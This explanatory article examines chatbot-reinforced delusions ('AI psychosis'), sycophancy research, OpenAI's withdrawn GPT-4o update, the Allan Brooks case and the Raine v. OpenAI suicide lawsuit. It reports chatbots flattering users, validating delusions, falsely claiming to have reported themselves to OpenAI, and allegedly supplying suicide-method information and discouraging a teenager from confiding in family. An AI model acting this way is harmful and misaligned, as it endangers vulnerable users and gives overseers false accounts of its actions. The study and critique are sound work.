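# Chatbot-reinforced delusions ("AI psychosis") and the Raine v. OpenAI lawsuit

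## What "AI psychosis" means and how a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

"AI psychosis" is a press term for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy use of a chatbot. It is not a diagnosis. The term spread in 2025, when journalists and psychiatrists described people whose false beliefs had grown stronger during long conversations with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT. In most of these cases ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Their lawsuit does not concern a delusion, but it raises some of the same questions about how a chatbot responds when a person in difficulty talks to it at great length.

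Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. A delusion is a false belief held with conviction despite clear evidence against it. The press term "AI psychosis" is broader than most of the reports behind it. H. Morrin, a researcher at King's College London quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), saw clear delusional beliefs in the cases Morrin's team analysed, but no hallucinations or disordered thought. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower phrase "AI-associated delusions".

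Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of saying what is accurate. A chatbot can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "No, you did what was right for you", it contradicts and flatters them at once. Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to harm a person's relationships, duties or wellbeing, whether or not the person believes anything false.

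### Cause, aggravation or subject matter

Discussions of AI psychosis tend to conflate three claims. A chatbot might cause an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen an existing illness, making a delusion firmer or an episode longer. Or it might only supply the subject of a delusion that would have arisen anyway. Technology often plays this last role. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who had the impression that smartphones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts. Chatbots can easily become the subject of such beliefs because replies in natural language can lead people to see intentions behind the words.

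A chat log alone can rarely show whether a chatbot produced a person's false belief or illness drove the person to the chatbot. People in a first episode of psychosis often type their delusional ideas into search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and a chatbot can take the search engine's place. So a log of someone discussing a conspiracy for ten hours a day is what one would expect in either case.

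The distinction between causing psychosis and worsening it is also unclear. Psychiatrists commonly think of psychosis as the result of stress acting on an existing vulnerability. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism of this kind, in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with the model's sycophancy and false output. On this view, a chatbot could trigger a first episode in someone with no psychiatric history and still be harmless to most people.

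### Østergaard's hypothesis

In August 2023, before there were verified cases, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might trigger or maintain delusions in people prone to psychosis. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts that part of his argument was about the cognitive dissonance of an exchange that feels like talking to someone alive when the user knows it is with a machine. Østergaard also worried that a chatbot would readily confirm far-fetched ideas. His examples were hypothetical and included a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

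Østergaard returned to the subject two years later in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), after users, relatives and journalists had written to him about episodes that resembled his examples. He now explained them mainly by sycophancy. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he describes how a user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot supports it, and repetition carries the thought further from reality. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it. That caution seems right, because people who write to a psychiatrist known for this hypothesis have usually already linked the episode to a chatbot. Their letters show that such episodes may exist, but cannot show how common they are or what started them.

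### Why chatbots agree

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns from a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then adjust it, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score sample replies and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores are a proxy for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities that are hard to measure. But people tend to prefer information that fits their existing beliefs, and training on their scores passes that preference to the model. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this a proxy failure because the model's scores improve while its replies drift from what the scores were meant to measure.

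*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 1,604 people read replies from, or chatted with, an AI that either took their side in a personal dispute or did not. Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use that model again. Training a model on such ratings will push it towards agreement, even if no one intends it.

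Existing models already lean that way. The same researchers gave 11 of them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts can be wrong, but errors in both directions would not produce such a one-sided result across the team's other datasets. In the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

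On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that gave too much weight to user approval. The training had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

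OpenAI's review process had missed the fault. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. User approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, and a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when they are asked whether they like it. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

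The April update cannot be the whole explanation, though it is sometimes treated as one. It was live for less than a week, too short to account for a belief that grew over months. The GPT-4o version that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, before the update. The update strengthened a tendency the model already had, and the rollback returned users to a milder form of it.

### What changes as a conversation grows

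The model writes each reply by producing a likely continuation of the conversation so far. If forty earlier messages, including the chatbot's own, praise the user's theory as a great discovery, the next reply is likely to praise it too. The model need not hold any belief for this to happen. It adapts to the conversation, much as it would if the user had asked for a detective story.

Safeguards are the training, filters and product features meant to prevent harmful replies or direct a user to help. They can weaken in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages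 give an answer that breaks its own rules. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might miss the danger and, by exploring the idea with curiosity, "subtly reinforce it".

OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the weakness exists, but the company gave no figures for how long a conversation must run before this happens or how often it does. One plausible reason for the weakness is that developers test mostly on short simulated conversations. Dohnány and colleagues point out that real conversations can span days.

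Before chatbots had memory features, a new chat began without the history of earlier ones. These features store details about a user and feed them into later conversations, so a story the user and chatbot have built together can continue in a new chat. After the April rollback, OpenAI wrote that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

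A friend who hears the same theory every night will eventually object or need to sleep, but a chatbot is available at any hour. The scoping review lists lost sleep and social withdrawal among the risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use may increase. Østergaard tested ChatGPT by posing as a man who was at least mildly manic. It praised his energy, kept up with his racing thoughts and wrote a pitch for an astrological cryptocurrency. He judged that the conversation could have continued all night, but he acknowledges that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot's responses.

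Emotional reliance can contribute to the same process, because a person who prefers the chatbot's company hears fewer objections from other people. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Lonely people may also use chatbots more to begin with.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues combine these factors into a feedback loop they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user, who like most people gives extra weight to confirmation, then states the suspicion more firmly. That statement becomes part of the conversation history and shapes the chatbot's next reply, and the cycle repeats. The researchers compare the extreme case to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share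 and reinforce in each other.

To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia and opened by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. After allowing for each side's own earlier scores, the researchers found that higher paranoia in a chatbot message predicted higher paranoia in the user's next message (a regression coefficient of 0.37). The influence of the user on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

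This simulation is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people, because the same model generated both sides of the conversation. The model adapts to the text it receives, so the simulated user and the chatbot were almost certain to influence each other. A person may get bored, argue or talk to someone else. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's personas, so the simulation cannot show that an ordinary chatbot would adopt the paranoid persona on its own. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative, but two of them, who work in UK mental health clinics, report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

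### What agreement is worth as evidence

The loop does not require poor reasoning, as an invented example shows. A user gives an idea a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. She puts it to a chatbot, which agrees. She assumes that it is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should then double her odds, which takes her to 18%. Four more agreements bring her to

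$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2^5=\frac{32}{9}, \qquad \frac{32}{32+9}\approx 78\%.$$

Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption is wrong because a chatbot that always agrees is as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 1, so her estimate should still be 10% after any number of rounds.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether a more careful reasoner would avoid delusion. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false view. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true view. An impartial reply reports one at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view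 she just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. She then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming every reply is impartial. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false view, which with these settings takes twelve more replies supporting the false view than the true one.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was measurably more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations when every reply was. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less harm than one that invented facts to suit the simulated user, so the harm came partly from the chatbot presenting her own opinion back to her as evidence.

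Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot can still push the user toward the false view by choosing which true fact to present. When she voices that view, at least one of the two true facts will favour it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random.

Warning users also helped. A user who knew that the chatbot could be sycophantic, and who estimated how often it was, developed a false belief far less often. Her risk was still elevated when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but above 50% the sycophancy became easy to detect. Some excess risk remained even when the user was warned and the chatbot was limited to true statements. For a warned user, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that lied, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

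The paper presents its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist being misled. That limit applies only to people who, like the reasoner, get all their information from the chatbot and cannot look anything up or ask a friend. A more basic problem is that an ideal Bayesian would drop a false belief once good contrary evidence arrived, whereas a delusion is by definition a belief that withstands such evidence. The model therefore explains how a sound mind can be misled, but not how a belief becomes fixed.

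Real people's views also shift when a chatbot agrees with them, though over a much smaller range. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified. Those given the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Both groups called their chatbot objective or fair about equally often, so those given the agreeable version made much the same mistake as in the invented example.

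The comparison chatbot condemned the participant, so the study measured the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and a neutral chatbot's effect might have been anywhere in between. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, which is a fair reading for small shifts in self-justification but not for psychosis. Psychosis may depend on vulnerabilities that an average across online volunteers would hide, and the researchers measured no psychotic symptoms. They also chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress. A direct test would have to expose people prone to psychosis to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, and it is hard to imagine an ethics committee approving that.

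## The delusions reported in 2025 and what clinical evidence shows

Without such an experiment, the evidence comes from past episodes. The best documented is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from Ontario, Canada, who says he had no history of mental illness. For about three weeks in May 2025, he believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. On 8 August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times published an article tracing the belief through his roughly 3,000-page ChatGPT transcript.

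### The Allan Brooks case

Brooks had used ChatGPT for a few years, for recipes and work emails and, after his marriage ended, to talk through his feelings. On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked the chatbot about the number. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He wondered whether numbers might change over time. ChatGPT told him "You've just pierced the veil" 36 messages after his first question.

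They called the theory chronoarithmics. ChatGPT wrote code to test it, and Brooks ran the code though he could not tell what it did. ChatGPT soon claimed that the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian federal police, among others. Two days later ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains before going out. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and sleeping badly.

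All this began eight days after OpenAI started withdrawing its sycophantic April update to GPT-4o. The restored version was evidently still sycophantic enough to reinforce delusions.

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real, and requested an honest opinion more than 50 times, according to Futurism's summary of the Times analysis. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy". When he said he had not finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in "some role-playing loop", which was close to the truth, and it told him that it was not. His brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT responded by listing reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

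He also sought outside opinions. Four old friends saw screenshots and were enthusiastic. Google's chatbot Gemini told him that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern Einstein. Most of the experts he contacted never replied, and their silence began to weaken his certainty, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). On 24 May, having realised that his earlier question to Gemini was leading, he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour relaying each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was false.

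Gemini's part in his recovery is weak evidence that a second chatbot makes a good safeguard, since the same product had given him flattering answers days earlier. It is unclear whether Brooks had a delusion in the strict sense. He doubted the theory throughout and gave it up within an hour of hearing a sustained case against it, much like the misled but rational user in Chandra and colleagues' model. But his brother's alarm had not persuaded him, and his fear of surveillance looks more like illness than a mathematical mistake. He was also smoking a lot of cannabis, which can contribute to psychosis.

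Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how, at the end of the conversation, Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had done so and that people would review the case, but it had no means of reporting itself. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether they were true. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself and received mostly generic replies, though Milton quotes one that acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

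Adler then ran the transcript through classifiers (programs that label text for particular features) that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. In one conversation of more than 200 messages, they labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that Brooks was special. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* presents similar figures as if they covered the whole exchange. Neither account gives scores for an ordinary conversation, such as one about planning a holiday, which might also contain a great deal of agreement. The figures support Adler's practical complaint that OpenAI had tools capable of flagging this conversation and apparently did not act on them. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to distress.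 Brooks sued the company in November 2025.

### What the press reports can establish

Other reports preceded the Brooks story. In May 2025 Rolling Stone described people whose partners had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, and in June Futurism published similar accounts from families. Hill's first long report for the New York Times, also in June, included a man named Torres. ChatGPT had told him that the world "was built to contain you", as Longreads recounts. Like Brooks, Torres had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. By August, Morrin's team at King's College London had found 17 reported cases to examine, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

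Some cases ended far worse than Brooks's. Alex Taylor, who was 35 and had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Nolan writes that ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, before its safeguards took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot Taylor dead the same day.

Reports like these establish that such episodes occur, and the transcripts show what the chatbot contributed. Like the letters Østergaard received, they cannot show how often the episodes happen, and reporters look for striking cases. Publicity also brings out cases that might otherwise never have been counted. James, from upstate New York, had spent $900 on equipment to free what he believed was a conscious ChatGPT. He recognised his own situation only when he read an article about Brooks, and then joined the support group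 that Brooks had helped to found.

*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* raises a more basic objection, that the reported cases could be coincidental. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population. If ChatGPT had no effect on mental health and its users fell ill at the average rate, about 100,000 of them would still develop such a disorder each year. Many would have been talking to ChatGPT beforehand, and reporters would need to find only a few of these cases to write about them.

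Coincidence is a poor explanation for Brooks's delusions because his transcript shows that ChatGPT introduced the claims about broken encryption and surveillance. Without such evidence, when we know only that someone used ChatGPT and became psychotic, coincidence is a good explanation.

### Patients and their records

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who needed hospital care after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. He gave this number in a social media post, not a published case series, and did not present AI as the only cause.

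Psychiatrists at the same university published a fuller account of one patient, a woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as new-onset psychosis. Her doctors thought she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a mania to which lack of sleep had contributed. She had an existing mood disorder, took prescription stimulants, had gone without sleep and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Any of these factors could have mattered more than the chatbot, and a single case cannot separate their effects, so this is not a clear example of a chatbot making a healthy person ill.

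In two reports from 2026, the chatbot looks more like an obstacle to recovery than a cause of illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, though they did not consider it the primary cause. Milton describes a man in Toronto who refused mood stabilisers after his chatbot validated his doubts about them. A chatbot could do serious harm in this way even if it played no part in starting the illness.

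The largest clinical study, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, comes from Østergaard's group in Denmark. The researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read every note. They judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 cases of delusions, six of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five of eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

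These cases came from clinical notes, not from people contacting journalists. The search period ended on 12 June 2025, before most of the press coverage, so the idea of "AI psychosis" can hardly have prompted many of the notes. The study is therefore a useful check on the journalism, and it suggests that clinicians were independently noticing something similar.

The records cannot provide a rate, however. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the search must have missed users, and staff who did hear about a chatbot were probably more likely to record it if it seemed to be causing trouble. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the records cannot show how many cases went unrecorded. They also cannot show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and the researchers say that they have not demonstrated a direct causal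 link. Østergaard still advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, which is sensible because the precaution has little downside.

### Chat logs and simulated patients

Medical notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the full chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message using a list of 28 features. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

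The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only a little over half of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth.

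When the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o. Some were with its successor, GPT-5, and these also contained sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few of them to compare the two models.

The pattern in Brooks's transcript also appears in other users' logs. But these logs are not fully independent of the press cases, because many participants came through the support group he helped to found and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers also left out logs that showed no delusions and had none from untroubled users for comparison, so they cannot rule out that heavy users who never became deluded received just as much flattery.

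Simulations allow a fairer comparison between chatbots because every chatbot can receive the same messages. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues in London tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user's delusion gradually emerged. McGill University describes an example in which Gemini missed signs of a crisis and wished the user well. Clegg writes in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* that all the models may fail to challenge delusional content to some extent.

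Models can differ greatly in how they respond to delusions. In April 2026, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London published a test of five models, which 404 Media lists as GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). This suggests that chatbots do not inevitably reinforce delusions.

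Such tests measure what a chatbot writes, but they can't show whether it would make a real person ill, because the users are simulated. The scripts may also be unrealistic. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how a team at MIT built more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases, so the scenarios share whatever was unusual about the cases that reached the news. Researchers also usually test the models through a programming interface meant for developers, while the public uses an app, and results from one may not hold for the other. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

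### Emotional reliance

Researchers have studied emotional reliance on chatbots in a randomised trial, but there is no such trial for delusions. In early 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The nine groups each combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Those who used it for longer each day tended to end the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

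The researchers randomised the form and topic of the conversations, but participants chose how long to talk. The trial's most quoted result, the link between longer use and loneliness, is therefore a correlation, and lonely people may simply have talked for longer. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier than not using one.

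The chat logs are similarly ambiguous. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to send and receive them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* likewise reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms.

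### The dispute over the term

Psychiatrists interviewed by Wired and Nature in September 2025 objected to the term "AI psychosis" because it suggests a new illness with a known cause, when nobody has shown either, and because most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" for the second reason. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from October 2025, places chatbots in a long history of media that have featured in delusions. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

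The history is a good argument against a new diagnosis, but chatbots differ from the technologies in earlier delusions because they reply to the user, and those replies can extend a delusional belief. The influencing machine did not exist, and radios and televisions do not adapt their broadcasts to a listener's suspicions.

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard responds to the lack of evidence by calling for clinicians to publish case reports so that the field can "move beyond just having stories from the press". Researchers can do this before agreeing on a name for the phenomenon. His own group found its 38 patients by searching for the word "chatbot", and would have found none if it had waited for an official diagnosis.

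### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published on 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together.

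News reports often quote the estimate of 560,000, which includes everyone who seemed unwell, whether ChatGPT had made them worse, helped them or made no difference. People with psychotic illnesses use ChatGPT too, so some would show signs in any given week even if it were harmless. Detecting an effect would require comparing ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it, and OpenAI offered no such comparison. The estimate also dates from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so it may not apply to the months when most of the reported delusions developed.

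Detection is a separate problem. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. An invented example shows how. Suppose that 560,000 of the 800 million users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them, or 504,000. Suppose it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to about 799,000 people. The share of its flags that are wrong is then

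$$\frac{799{,}000}{799{,}000+504{,}000}\approx 61\%.$$

The detector would report 1.3 million people, more than twice the true number.

OpenAI's own detector must raise fewer false alarms than this if the 0.07% is simply the share of users it flags, because false alarms alone would otherwise exceed that figure. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and the same 90% catch rate, only about 160,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be genuine cases. Adding the cases the detector missed would bring the true total to about 178,000. With no false alarms, the total would be about 622,000. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, and Georgetown Law (2025) criticises the company for not describing its method in detail.

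False alarms are common even among people far more troubled than the average user. Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages their program had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

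## Raine v. OpenAI: the allegations, the defence and the state of the case

Anyone in distress can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, or contact a local crisis line or emergency services elsewhere.

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), which are not court findings, draw on chat logs his parents found on his devices after his death.

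### The alleged course of events

Adam, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He asked about geometry and Spanish verbs, and later about universities and the rules for new drivers. That autumn he began to confide in it, writing that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and grandmother died. In December he told it that he sometimes thought about suicide.

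The Raines allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving their son information about suicide methods. It sometimes included crisis resources but kept answering when he pressed for more. By March he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. Late that month he told it about several suicide attempts. ChatGPT expressed concern and at times suggested medical attention, but it allegedly told him how to hide an injury.

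On 27 March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. In April, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. In the last conversation, hours before his death, it allegedly gave him more information about suicide methods.

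The case is chiefly about suicide and emotional reliance, not delusion, but some of ChatGPT's alleged replies resemble those in the delusion reports. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks reasons to dismiss his brother's worry about him. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Such replies would have weakened the influence of someone who might have helped. Both users also talked to GPT-4o at great length.

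### What the complaint's figures can show

The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI's systems allegedly never stopped a conversation, and the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk.

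The 1,275 mentions are weaker evidence against OpenAI than they appear, partly because a chatbot usually writes more than its user does. The count also includes replies that recommend a suicide prevention line, as well as harmful ones.

The flags are more serious because they suggest that software could have spotted the danger. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had these scores at the time. The Raines say the company tracked them in real time, but OpenAI offers the same software to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have produced the scores afterwards from the chat logs. In that case, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected. The 0% score supports the claim that the safeguards were defective, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems recognised the danger on the final night.

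### The claims and the remedies

The complaint makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. One is that GPT-4o's design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits. The other is that OpenAI failed to warn users and parents of dangers such as dependence. Two negligence claims cover the same faults, but for these the Raines must show that OpenAI did not take reasonable care.

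In a fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, the parents allege that the company engaged in unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, including practising psychotherapy without a licence and breaking the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In the wrongful death claim, they seek compensation for their own loss. The survival action covers the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

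The Raines want damages, including punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's subscription. They also want a court order requiring age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, warnings about dependence, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The order would also require OpenAI to tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and to make ChatGPT end any conversation about suicide methods.

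The Raines argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text and some kinds of image. In their examples, it declines but does not end the conversation, and in one it offers to help with something else. These examples support their demand for refusals that users cannot talk their way around better than they support automatically ending conversations.

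### Did OpenAI remove a safeguard?

In October 2025 the Raines filed *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which makes the same seven claims but emphasizes intent more. The original complaint blamed a rushed launch for contradictory rules, and the amended one also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule against discussing suicide because refusals reduced engagement. Intent matters because punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud, and a conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice.

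The argument depends on three OpenAI documents. The earliest is a set of guidelines dated July 2022, which the company published in February 2023. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that they told ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content. The amended complaint reproduces the list of such content, which includes content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The rule covers requests for this content, not disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so it is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines take it to be.

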